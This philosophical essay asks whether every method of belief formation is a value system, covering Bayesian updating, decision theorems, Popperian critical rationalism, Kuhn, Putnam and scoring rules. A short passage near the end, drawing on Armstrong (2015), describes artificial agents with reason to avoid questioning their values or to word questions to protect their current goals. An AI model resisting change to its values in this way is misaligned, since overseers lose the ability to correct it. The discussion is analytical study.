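# Is every epistemology a value system?

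## What does it mean to say that an epistemology is a value system?

To say that every epistemology is a value system is to say that anyone who adopts a method for forming beliefs thereby adopts values. Opponents answer that the same method can serve any goal. Their favourite example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns by the same rule whatever reward it receives. The two sides often have different claims in mind, which is hard to notice because they use the same words.

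Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, but in this dispute "an epistemology" means, more narrowly, a method for forming and revising beliefs from evidence, together with the norms that recommend it. A norm is a standard for how something ought to go. "People grow more confident of a claim they have heard often" describes human psychology, while "grow more confident only when the evidence improves" is a norm. Axtell (2021) makes the same distinction in *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue*, where normative work assesses or guides and does not aim to describe or to explain causes.

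An epistemic value is something that people prize because it is, or leads to, true or accurate belief. In *Science and Values*, Ratti gives the examples of a theory's fit with observation, its internal consistency and its power to explain. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political or practical, such as safety or profit. Philosophers of science often write "values" when they mean only the non-epistemic ones; *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* explicitly adopts this shorthand. A philosopher who calls a method value-free may therefore agree that the method aims at truth.

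A value system is a ranking of outcomes, or a set of final goals (goals pursued for their own sake), that an agent uses to decide what to pursue. Holding a single value is not enough. Someone can prize accuracy above everything else in an argument, but that alone won't help them decide whether a town should spend its money on parks or roads. So even if a method involves values, it takes a further argument to show that the method is a value system.

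### Four readings of the slogan

The slogan has at least four readings:

1. People choose their methods because of their values (the motive reading).
2. The norms of a method, such as truth or simplicity, are themselves values (the norm reading).
3. Nobody can run a method without making non-epistemic value judgements (the judgement reading).
4. A method fixes what its user should ultimately pursue (the goal reading).

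Hardly anyone disputes the motive reading, that people take up methods because of what they value. A doctor may learn statistics to save her patients, and a trader may learn the same statistics to get rich. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, the philosopher of science Zina Ward calls the broad claim that science involves non-epistemic values "fairly trivial" in one sense. People pursue science partly for health, products and policy, and they spend more on human diseases than on koala diseases. But the doctor and the trader may use identical formulas, so a person's reason for adopting a method is poor evidence about what the method contains.

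The norm reading has more content. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg cites the criteria that Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, listed for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Kuhn held that these criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. Even people who want science to be "value-free" usually allow values of this sort. Sterkenburg notes that the philosopher Heather Douglas has suggested their ideal would be better named an ideal of epistemic values only.

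Someone can accept all this and still reject the goal reading. Axtell cites the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard's warning against confusing epistemic value, which belongs to truth and the other ends of inquiry, with "the value of the epistemic", which is the usefulness of true beliefs for moral or practical ends. A true belief can be good as a belief and still matter to nobody. In one of Ward's examples, estimating the number of ants in her backyard and studying the mutations that shape the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus would both produce new knowledge. The reason to fund the work on the virus is practical and moral, and it doesn't come from any standard of good belief.

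Philosophers of science have argued at length over the judgement reading. It opposes the value-free ideal, which the paper *Inductive risk* formulates as a demand that scientists keep significant non-epistemic judgements out of strictly scientific choices as far as they can. Ward calls many of the arguments against this ideal "inevitability arguments". The conclusion of each is that non-epistemic values must settle a choice that the evidence and the epistemic values leave open. One such choice is how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, given the risk of being wrong (philosophers call this inductive risk). Another is which background assumptions to use when deciding what a piece of evidence bears on. If these arguments work, they show that anyone using a method must bring some values to it, but not which values. The values a user has to bring are also not supplied by the method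 itself.

Only the goal reading would make an epistemology a value system in the sense defined above. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) denies something close to it. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A method of inference is at most one part of intelligence, but if skill at inference is part of it, the thesis implies that an agent could reason very well and have almost any final goal.

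### How values bear on a choice

Some versions of the slogan look obviously true, and a taxonomy in *On "Value-Laden" Science* (Ward 2021) helps explain why. In that taxonomy, a value can motivate a choice, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it.

A value can justify a choice without motivating it. Ward imagines a man called Peter who becomes a vegetarian. The climate and the welfare of animals both justify his choice, but he makes it to fit in with his vegetarian friends. Her example of a value causing a choice is a policy that the National Institutes of Health, the American funder of medical research, adopted in 2015. The agency was concerned that biomedical research had long excluded female organisms, so the policy encourages researchers to collect data on sex and to break down their results by it. Concern for equality therefore helps to cause the choices of researchers who follow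 the policy, even if they don't care about equality or know where the policy came from. To show how a choice can affect values, Ward uses a model of storm surges. Local governments base evacuation orders on it, so the modellers' choices affect whether people live, whatever the modellers intended.

The slogan is easy to defend if it refers only to the two causal relations. In Sterkenburg's summary of Ward's argument, values enter the decision to begin a research project, and everything later in the project is causally downstream of that decision. It is also "basically tautological" that a choice affects things people care about when mistakes have practical consequences. The same goes for any method of inference that anybody actually uses, because someone with wants decided to use it and its conclusions will probably make a difference to someone. A defender of the slogan who means no more than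 this is right, but hasn't said anything an opponent denied. For this reason Sterkenburg, whose subject is the design of learning algorithms, sets the causal relations aside and asks only which values motivate or justify the designers' choices.

Claims about motives and justifications can be false, and one long-running exchange is about whether such a claim is true. Suppose the evidence leaves a scientist with two equally acceptable options. Gregor Betz, a defender of the value-free ideal, pointed out that she could roll a die, in which case it is hard to see which moral or political assumption she has accepted. P. D. Magnus replied that the decision to randomise itself involves values. For example, someone who flips a coin between two restaurants still wants lunch and doesn't want to spend long deciding.

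Ward thinks that whether the die is a counterexample depends on how values are supposed to relate to the scientist's choice. The die is irrelevant to the claim that her choice will affect things people care about, because it will do so however she makes it. It is a counterexample to the claim that non-epistemic values must motivate her to take one option over the other. Whether it is a counterexample to the causal claim depends on whether values always influence a decision to randomise, which Ward leaves unsettled. On justification, Ward accepts that a person who rolls a die doesn't need non-epistemic values to defend the result, but only because she has given up defending it at all. This last version matters most for the judgement reading, since Ward holds that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about what it takes to justify a choice.

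On her account, many disagreements about values in science end once each side states which relation it means. If one author calls a choice value-laden because it affects people, and another denies this because nobody's politics motivated the choice, both are right because they mean different relations.

This taxonomy does not include the goal reading. In all four relations, the values are already there, and a choice either responds to them or affects them. Under the goal reading, a person first adopts the method, which then supplies the values. Finding more values that motivate, justify or cause the use of a method therefore does not support the goal reading.

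### Two boxes and a detector

A small calculation shows the gap. One of two closed boxes holds a prize. Before seeing any evidence, a reasoner gives each box a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are called the prior. A detector that is right 80% of the time, wherever the prize is, then points to the left box.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Here it is 0.8 for "the prize is in the left box" and 0.2 for "the prize is in the right box". The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the reasoner has taken the evidence into account. Write L for "the prize is in the left box" and D for "the detector points left". Bayes' rule tells the reasoner to adopt as the new probability of L its probability given D, which works out as:

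P(L | D) = P(D | L) × P(L) / P(D)

P(D) is the overall probability that the detector points left. It points left correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and mistakenly with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so P(D) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The posterior probability is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the left box and 0.2 for the right.

The posterior equals the detector's accuracy only because the prior was even. A reasoner who began with 0.1 for the left box would get 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, from the same detector reading. Sterkenburg separates the general rule for learning from the prior that a reasoner puts into it, and holds that any choice of prior expresses restrictive assumptions. On the usual picture, though, these are assumptions about how things are, and a reasoner can think the prize is probably on the right without hoping that it is.

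This calculation doesn't depend on whether anybody wants the prize. The posterior would still be 0.8 if the box held a wasps' nest.

Wanting enters when the reasoner has to open a box. For that she needs a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for her. Let u be the utility of finding the prize and v the utility of finding an empty box. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

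Open the left box: 0.8u + 0.2v

Open the right box: 0.2u + 0.8v

According to expected utility theory, the reasoner should choose the action with the larger sum. The 0.8 and the 0.2 came from the prior and the detector, but she must get u and v from somewhere else before she can compare the sums.

Critics of the Bayesian approach have noticed this gap too. *reply to benelliott about Popper issues*, a 2011 forum post by a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper, complains that Bayesianism does not help anyone work out which outcomes are desirable and "just lets you assume it". This was meant as a criticism, but it is also a large concession, because it implies that Bayesianism does not itself set its user's goal.

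The example is compatible with the other three readings. Suppose the prize is a ring that belonged to a woman's grandmother. She uses the detector because she loves her family, so a value motivated her choice of method. She cares about accuracy and would not use a horoscope instead. She also has to decide whether 0.8 is high enough to tell her mother that she knows where the ring is, since false hope would be cruel. Her cousin, who would be glad if the ring stayed lost, also gets 0.8 from the same prior and detector. Bayes' rule does not determine what either of them should hope for.

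"It can serve any goal" is thus an answer only to the goal reading. *General purpose intelligence* makes the point about AIXI and its computable relatives, which work for whatever utility function someone plugs into them. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on why a particular person adopted a particular method. A method that serves any goal can also have a built-in preference for simple hypotheses over complicated ones, which is the sort of thing the norm reading is about. And if nobody can accept a conclusion without judging how bad a mistake would be, then every user has to make that judgement, including the woman and her cousin, though they may well make it differently.

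A defender of the goal reading can either show that u and v follow from the method or deny that a method which leaves them unspecified is a complete epistemology. Some of Popper's followers lean toward the second option. In the discussion under *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a forum post about a talk by the physicist David Deutsch, one of them asserts that moral statements are part of epistemology and do not depend on humans or local circumstances.

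## Must a theory of knowledge also tell us what to value?

In April 2011 a follower of Popper who posted as "curi" argued with several Bayesians on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where Bayesian methods were popular. A paper by the economist Max Albert prompted one of the threads. The Bayesians held that expected utility theory lets a person work out the right action from her preferences and her probabilities for the rival theories. The Popperian side replied that "given my preferences" is "such a huge given" and leaves many important questions unanswered. They argued that a Bayesian would need a second epistemology for morality, and that if it worked, she might as well use it for everything.

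One Bayesian replied that people can learn about their preferences by observing their own brains. When asked how this would show which preferences are good to have, they wanted to leave morality out. They offered to argue as a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Even that agent shouldn't trade 200 paperclips for a lottery ticket that can win at most 100. On this view, anyone can assume any goal, and the method then helps them reach it.

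The argument from the Popperian complaint to the slogan has three steps. First, there are truths about what is worth pursuing. Second, a complete epistemology covers every kind of truth. Third, a complete epistemology therefore covers what its user should pursue, which makes it a value system.

Even if there are moral truths, which a Bayesian can dispute, it doesn't follow that a theory of knowledge must tell us what to value. A theory covers a kind of truth if it gives us a way to investigate it. A method that covers chemistry doesn't contain the periodic table, and two people could apply the same method to moral questions for years and still disagree. The complaint also doesn't show that Bayesians must stay out of morality. If "murder is wrong" is true or false, a Bayesian can give it a probability, but the likelihoods are difficult because it is unclear what anyone should expect to observe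 if murder were wrong that they wouldn't observe otherwise. The Popperian side didn't claim to have a test either. It answered that people improve moral ideas the way they improve all others, by criticising them.

### Conjecture and criticism

In *Popperian Decision making*, curi sets out the method. People may suggest any idea, from any source, and may criticise any idea. They reject every idea that has drawn a criticism, though they may propose a repaired version, which counts as a new idea. If exactly one idea is left, they act on it. If several are left, each is open to the criticism that it fails to explain what is wrong with its rivals, so they reject them all. If none is left, they think of more, or become less ambitious and look for something that will do for now. No one ever has to justify an idea, and curi regards this as the method's great advantage, since every justification would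 need another behind it.

A commenter objected that everything important in curi's method depends on what "criticise" means. Suppose one computer program approves an idea only if its text contains the letter "e" exactly five times, and another approves only ideas printed on blue paper. Together they could follow all of curi's steps and settle on the first idea that passed both tests. The method finds truth only if its users already have good standards of criticism. The reply was that these standards are also conjectures, which people first get from their culture and then improve by further criticism.

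That account doesn't derive values from the method, though it may fairly describe how people learn. Suppose someone criticises a plan for a new road because it would be noisy. Whether noise is a flaw depends on how much quiet matters compared with a shorter drive. People who care about quiet will reject the plan, and people who don't will reject the criticism. Their values serve as standards of criticism and come from outside the method, much as the utilities u and v in the two-box example came from outside Bayes' rule. The standards can be criticised too, but that criticism will also need standards.

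### What the consistency theorems establish

The Bayesians repeatedly cited three mathematical results to support their confidence: the Dutch book argument, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the complete class theorem.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time and that together lose her money whatever happens. Take two closed boxes again, exactly one of which holds a prize, and a reasoner who gives probability 0.6 to the left box and 0.6 to the right. If she treats her probabilities as fair prices, she will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the prize is on the left, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is on the right. She has then spent £1.20, and exactly one ticket will pay:

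Prize on the left: £1.00 − £1.20 = −£0.20

Prize on the right: £1.00 − £1.20 = −£0.20

If she had given each box 0.3, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 60p in total, and she would have had to pay £1. People are safe from a sure loss of this kind if, and only if, their betting prices obey the rules of probability. Prices of 0.8 and 0.2 are safe, and so are 0.1 and 0.9.

The argument assumes that she would rather not lose the 20p, but money is only a convenient stake. The tickets could award paperclips to the paperclip maximiser, or debts to someone who wants to be poor.

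On the forum, the Popperian side asked how someone who went swimming or picked a nickname for a friend without first assigning probabilities could fall victim to a Dutch book. The reply was that one can imagine bets on the results of each choice. A commenter defending the Bayesian view nevertheless doubted that Dutch books are common in real life outside the obvious settings. This dispute is about whether people need precise probabilities. A Bayesian who won it would have shown only that a person's bets should be consistent with one another, not what the person's goals should be.

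The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences among lotteries, which are options that give various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
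- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Her choices determine u except for its zero point and unit, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

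A Bayesian on the forum illustrated transitivity with ice cream. Someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, strawberry to chocolate, and vanilla to strawberry, and will pay one cent for each upgrade. Starting with vanilla, she pays three cents and ends up with vanilla again. To avoid this, she has to reverse at least one preference, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Three flavours form three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of strict preference. Two are loops. The other six are the possible rankings of the flavours, and all of them are consistent with the theorem.

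The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns decision rules, which assign an action to each possible piece of evidence. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Wald showed that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is either the best rule on average for some prior or a limit of such rules.

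For example, the woman looking for her grandmother's ring has the same 80% detector and may open one of the two boxes. Her cousin, who wants the ring to stay lost, must also open one and hopes to find it empty. The table gives the probability that each gets the outcome they don't want.

| Rule | Woman, ring on left | Woman, ring on right | Cousin, ring on left | Cousin, ring on right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
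| Open the box the detector points to | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Open the other box | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always open the left box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always open the right box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the woman, opening the box the detector doesn't point to is inadmissible, since following the detector is better wherever the ring is. Each of the remaining rules is best for some prior. Always opening the left box, for instance, is best if her prior probability for the left is above 0.8, because the ring is then still more likely to be there even when the detector points right. For the cousin, following the detector is inadmissible and defying it is sensible. The theorem applies to both of them, but it can't rule anything out until someone specifies which outcomes are bad.

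The Popperian who argued about this theorem objected that a statistics textbook a Bayesian had cited defines a decision rule as a fixed function from data to actions, whereas people come up with new ideas while they are deciding. Another commenter partly agreed, conceding that the theory takes the list of possible actions as given and that people often do well by noticing an action nobody had listed. This limits what the theorem covers, but thinking of a cleverer way to find a ring doesn't give someone a reason to want it.

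### Popper's decision for reason

Popper thought that values come before any method. In chapter 24 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he described rationalism as a readiness to listen to criticism and learn from experience, summed up as "I may be wrong and you may be right". He then considered a stricter rationalist, who accepts only what argument or experience can support. Neither can support that rule, so by her own standard she should reject it. And since arguments persuade only people who are already willing to listen to them, no argument could lead someone to adopt the rationalist attitude. Popper concluded that rationalism rests on a decision, which he called a faith in reason.

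Popper considered the choice to rely on argument a moral decision because it affects how we treat other people. If anyone might spot my mistake, I have a reason to hear everyone impartially and to support the institutions that protect free criticism. He thought that people who give up on argument will eventually tend to settle their conflicts by force. In his view, a person can consider these consequences before choosing, but they don't determine her choice.

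Popper's student W. W. Bartley thought this conceded too much. He argued that a rationalist can hold every belief open to criticism, including her rationalism, without claiming to have justified any of them, so she needs no leap of faith. If he is right, the choice of rationalism is open to argument, though she still has to be willing to listen.

Either way, she takes up critical discussion because she already cares about truth or peace. That is the motive reading of the slogan, with the addition that practising the method with other people requires treating them decently. The addition is substantial, because impartiality and free speech are moral and political values. But two people can practise the method faithfully for forty years and still disagree about inheritance tax. In any case, it would be odd to cite Popper in support of the goal reading, since earlier in the same book he denies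 that anyone can derive norms from facts.

In the discussion of *Popperian Decision making*, the Popperian side tries to derive a politics from fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs may be mistaken. They argue that force is irrational because the other person in any disagreement might be right, and if I impose my will, I get my way whether or not I am right. Self-defence is different because the attacker has already stopped reason from deciding the outcome. The post credits the argument to the political philosopher William Godwin. One commenter replied that practically any other philosophy can lead to the same conclusions, while another found the argument strong but not fundamental.

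The argument works best where people disagree about what is true. A robber and his victim may agree on every fact, including who earned the money, and the robber may be modest about all his opinions. Using the argument to condemn him requires treating the robbery as a disagreement about what ought to happen and assuming that he cares about getting the answer right, when he may only want the wallet.

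### Deutsch on values and error correction

David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, ties learning to values more closely. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he agrees with the scientist and writer Jacob Bronowski that people cannot make scientific discoveries without holding certain values. A scientist has to care about truth and be open to change. Her community has to value tolerance, integrity and open debate, because a society that punishes criticism does not correct its mistakes.

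Deutsch also holds that values improve through criticism. He accepts David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", but replies that scientific theories don't follow from observations either. In both cases people look for good explanations, and facts can damage a moral explanation without contradicting it. His example is a slave in nineteenth-century America who writes a bestselling book. The book would not contradict the claim that Providence intends black people to be slaves. But many people understood that claim through a story about what black people were like, and the book might have undermined that story for them.

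The example shows that moral views often depend on factual beliefs, so refuting those beliefs can undermine the views. It would have less force against a slaveholder who didn't appeal to Providence and simply wanted cheap cotton. He may be as wrong as anybody, but his position doesn't depend on a factual claim that the book could refute.

Deutsch gives the boldest version of his idea in an imaginary dialogue in the same book, where Socrates wonders whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be the only moral imperative, from which all the others follow. If so, anyone committed to learning would have a fairly complete morality. But it is hard to see how the others would follow. A town choosing between parks and roads can keep its newspapers, elections and laboratories open whichever it picks. Deutsch could say that this is one more problem to solve by conjecture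 and criticism, but the townspeople would still need standards for criticising each proposal, and the imperative doesn't provide them.

### Squirrels, bison and the end of the universe

The thread under *reply to benelliott about Popper issues* contains an attempt to close this gap. The Popperian starts with any long-term goal, however silly, such as one to do with squirrels, or keeping the number of bison as low as possible. To pursue it across the whole universe, a person would need very advanced science and a society stable enough to survive meteors and exploding stars. That requires progress, which requires freedom and open criticism, so both goals lead to liberalism. The Popperian proposes repeating this for thousands of goals and keeping only the conclusions they share. On this view, those conclusions are the objective part of morality, and whatever varies with the starting goal is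 wrong.

A commenter replied with the example of a person born with a single desire, to kill him. She may behave well while she trains, but once she is confident of success she should drop everything else and do it. The Popperian answered that if she wants him to stay dead forever, she will need advanced knowledge to make sure nobody can revive him. The commenter later pointed out that most murderers don't worry about resurrection. Before that, he had proposed the goal of preventing liberalism. The Popperian replied that this too requires billions of years of liberalism first, and that such a person could safely destroy or control everything only at the very end, with power to spare.

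That answer undermines the Popperian's case, because the enemy of liberalism tolerates criticism for billions of years only as a means, and then does exactly what he wanted from the start. Conclusions that thousands of goals share are likely to be about means, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. A burglar and a nurse both want a reliable car, but it doesn't follow that either should value the car as a final goal. The Popperian needs a separate reason to think that final goals must agree before calling the parts that vary "wrong", and the commenter said he saw none.

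Learners also differ in how much they have to hold open to criticism. In one of the 2011 threads, a commenter was willing to change his position on gun control if a different policy served his core values better. He would not accept more human suffering as an end in itself, even if someone could prove that its goodness was written into the fabric of the universe. The Popperian side considered this closed-minded and pointed out that people do change their fundamental values. That is true, but the commenter hadn't refused to learn anything. He would have accepted the proof as information about the universe and still opposed suffering.

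An agent may even have a reason to avoid questioning its final goals. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considers artificial agents that are supposed to learn their values as they operate. Such an agent needs some initial motivation, since without any it would do nothing, not even learn. But most value systems give an agent a reason to keep its current values, because an agent that stops wanting something will usually stop bringing it about. So an agent that can influence its future values may avoid asking a question, or word it to get an answer it expects to prefer.

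This temptation can damage learning, because an agent that dodges questions about its values may miss facts that bear on them. Deutsch would be right to call that a failure to correct errors. But an agent could face every such fact and still keep its goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser needs colleagues who will tell it that its steel is brittle, and it can listen to a colleague who says that paperclips are pointless without coming to agree.

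Armstrong's claim covers only "most" value systems, and some people are exceptions. A person who wants her deepest aims to improve has every reason to expose them to criticism along with her beliefs. Popper and Deutsch both recommend something like this, and for her their method applies even to final goals. But the method does not supply the wish to improve those goals, since an agent without that wish can still learn facts, such as that its steel is brittle.

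## Is the pursuit of truth itself a value, and does it settle the method?

True beliefs are useful to any agent that wants its plans to work, even one that only wants paperclips, but this makes truth a means to other goals. The norm reading of the slogan is the stronger claim that the standards people use to tell good beliefs and theories from bad ones are themselves values. Much of its support comes from Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories.

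### Kuhn and Putnam on the standards of science

Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, gives five criteria for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He takes consistency to include a theory's fit with other accepted theories, and counts a theory as simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but can legitimately differ about how to apply them and which matters more when two conflict.

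Astronomers faced both difficulties in choosing between Ptolemy's system, in which the sun and planets circle the earth, and Copernicus's, in which the earth and planets circle the sun. Accuracy couldn't settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only by one measure. Predicting where Mars would be on a given night took about as much calculation in either system. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy needed two.

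Accuracy alone may also fail to settle which theory to choose. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights that chemists measured in reactions. The older theory, which attributed combustion to a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who valued accuracy above all else still had to decide which of these facts was more important to explain.

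This is why Kuhn calls the criteria values rather than rules. In *Scientific Rationality*, the philosopher Carl Hempel contrasts this view with the work of Rudolf Carnap, who tried to formulate precise rules for deciding which of two hypotheses the evidence makes more credible. Kuhn considered the search for such rules misguided.

The philosopher of science John Norton objects to calling Kuhn's criteria "values". In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (2021), he argues that people esteem values for their own sake and have some freedom to choose them. Scientists instead use Kuhn's criteria to get closer to the truth, and the world determines which criteria work, so a community can't make astrology reliable by deciding to value it.

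Norton is right that a scientist who prefers the simpler theory usually hopes that it is more likely to be true. But two chemists could have agreed that accuracy is only a means to truth and still disagreed about whether the weights or the metals mattered more. Their disagreement may have been a factual one about which kind of evidence is the better guide, in which case neither needed a value to settle it. Kuhn's examples show that scientists had no agreed rule, but there may still have been a right answer that nobody yet knew.

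Hilary Putnam was willing to call criteria such as simplicity and coherence values because he thought values could be objective. In *Beyond the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, he points out that scientists accepted Einstein's theory of gravitation and rejected Alfred North Whitehead's alternative fifty years before anyone thought of an experiment to decide between them. Einstein's theory seemed simpler. Putnam then asks what people mean when they call a theory simple or coherent. If they are only expressing approval, the justification of theories becomes entirely subjective. If they are naming a neutral property that some people happen to like, it is hard to see why "coherent" is a term of praise, or why calling a theory coherent, simple and explanatory can imply that we ought to accept it.

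Judgements of coherence guide people much as judgements of kindness do. Philosophers who doubt that ethical values are objective often complain that these values are vague, that cultures disagree about them and that no method settles the disagreements. Putnam replies that the same is true of coherence and simplicity, so anyone who accepts the complaint must also call good reasoning subjective.

He claims that standards of reasoning are part of our idea of human flourishing and make no sense apart from it. He calls instrumentalism, by which he means the view that reason exists only to make predictions, "itself a value system, albeit a sick one". Anyone who argues for that view, he says, must have intellectual interests beyond prediction.

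Putnam's comparison with ethics supports the norm reading well, since standards of reasoning concern what people ought to accept. But someone who ought to accept Einstein's theory may use it to guide a rescue ship or a missile. The claim about flourishing would connect the standards to wider goals, but two people with very different ideas of a good life can both prefer the simpler theory.

It is also unclear how many values are involved. *Instrumental Evaluation in Scientific Knowledge* questions whether scientists value simplicity and coherence independently of a theory's agreement with observation. If they like simple theories only because simple theories predict better, then simplicity is a means. Putnam's answer, summarised in First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy*, is that we cannot check whether our standards help us describe the world correctly without relying on those same standards.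 For example, a historian who wants to know whether simple theories have predicted better will have to choose between rival histories of science, and she will presumably prefer a coherent one. This limits how far anyone can test their own standards, but it doesn't make those standards ends in themselves.

### "If you want truth, use this method"

The American philosopher W. V. Quine described the part of epistemology that gives advice as "a branch of engineering", a technology for finding the truth. An engineer can say how thick a bridge's cables must be to carry a train without saying that anyone should build the bridge. In the 1980s, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan similarly read rules of method as hypothetical imperatives, instructions of the form "if you want this, do that".

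On this view, called epistemic instrumentalism, "test the drug against a placebo" is short for "if you want to know whether the drug works, test it against a placebo". The full sentence states a fact about means and ends that a poisoner and a doctor can both accept. The value lies in wanting to know whether the drug works, and the method doesn't supply that. Laudan added that people can check such claims against the historical record, by finding out whether scientists who followed a rule reached the goal more often than those who didn't. He thought truth was a poor choice of goal, because scientists can't tell when they have reached it, but the goal can just as well be successful prediction.

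In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey keeps truth as the goal. He thinks that Kuhn's values lack any grounding, and that rules of method are grounded by being reliable ways to reach the truth. He concedes that scientists must still judge which rules are relevant and how much weight to give each, so the if-clause doesn't remove the chemists' problem.

In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that evidence gives people reasons to believe something even when they don't have the goal of learning the truth about it. He had no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if he came across strong evidence that Russell was, he would have a strong reason to believe it. Similarly, if someone wants to have no beliefs about how a film ends, and a friend who has seen it blurts out the ending, she can't reasonably doubt him just because she didn't want to know.

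Instrumentalists can reply that people want true beliefs about whatever may turn out to matter, and rarely know in advance what that will be. A habit of following the evidence serves that goal, even if it sometimes spoils a film. But suppose the woman could switch the habit off for one evening with no downside. Believing her friend would then serve none of her goals, yet she would still have excellent evidence about the ending. Kelly's argument therefore seems stronger than the instrumentalists' reply.

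Adam Leite, replying to Kelly in 2007, offered instrumentalists a better defence. He distinguished what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe. The evidence about Russell's handedness supports the same conclusion whoever reads it, but a reader's goals help determine whether she ought to form a belief on the subject. This preserves instrumentalism about what people ought to believe, but makes evidential support independent of anyone's goals. Bayes' rule deals with evidential support, so if Leite is right, the rule doesn't need to include any goal, even a wish for truth.

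Berker (2013) explains in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that many epistemologists avoid Kelly's objection in another way. They assess beliefs by the goals of gaining truth and avoiding error, whether or not the believer has those goals. Similarly, a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain judges an action by how much of each it produces, even if the person who acted was indifferent to both. On the epistemologists' view, the film-goer's belief about the ending is good by a standard she never adopted.

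Ernest Sosa compares judgements about belief with judgements about wine and coffee, which also have their own standards. He thinks truth can be the basic standard for beliefs without being good absolutely. Perrine (2021), in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, replies that on this view someone who cared nothing for epistemic value would be making no mistake. He thinks she would be making one, and concludes that epistemic value is a kind of value in the full sense, which people are right to care about. His argument will not persuade anyone who sees no mistake. But if he is right, an epistemology that treats true belief as good for its own sake includes at least one final value. Choosing between an evening spent learning the names of mosses and an evening with a friend would still require other values.

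Max Albert, whose paper prompted one of the LessWrong threads, poses a dilemma about whether rationality is a means or an end. In the abstract quoted in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, he notes that economists describe the principles of rationality as norms, then explain why following them is in a person's own interest. If they are right, rationality is a means to an end, and its usefulness is a matter of fact. If the only argument for the principles is their intrinsic appeal, a commitment to rationality is itself irrational. Albert concludes that an adequate account must make it rational to be rational. It must also cover how people form beliefs, because choosing a means requires beliefs about its effects.

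An instrumentalist can accept that rationality is a means. The case against valuing rationality for its own sake is weaker than Albert suggests, because it assumes that a commitment is irrational unless there is a further reason for it. People can love music without a further reason, and someone could care about being reasonable in the same way.

Albert's demand that a method recommend itself is also too easy to meet. He prefers critical rationalism, on his account the rule that people should believe the hypothesis that has best withstood serious criticism. That rule could meet the demand, but so could the rule "believe whatever the oldest woman in the village says", if she told people to follow it.

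### Two ways to measure error

Suppose a forecaster cares only about accuracy and knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. She has to report a number x between 0 and 1. The perfect report would be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so her error will be 1 − x or x. She can measure how bad an error is by its size (absolute error) or by the square of its size (squared error). Her expected loss works like expected utility:

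Squared error: 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

Absolute error: 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The squared error is lowest when x is 0.7. The absolute error keeps falling as x rises, so if she measures error that way she should report that rain is certain. Wanting to be accurate doesn't determine which measure she should use.

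The meteorologist Glenn Brier came across this problem around 1950, when forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit the way their employers graded them. *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton's book, retells this in the chapter *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*. Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's temperature a 40% chance of being 10°C, a 30% chance of being 12°C and a 30% chance of being 20°C, and must name a single temperature. If her employer counts only exact hits, she should say 10. If he averages the absolute errors, she should say 12, the median. If he squares the errors before averaging them, she should say 13.6, the mean. Brier proposed asking forecasters for probabilities instead and grading those by squared error, a measure now called the Brier score.

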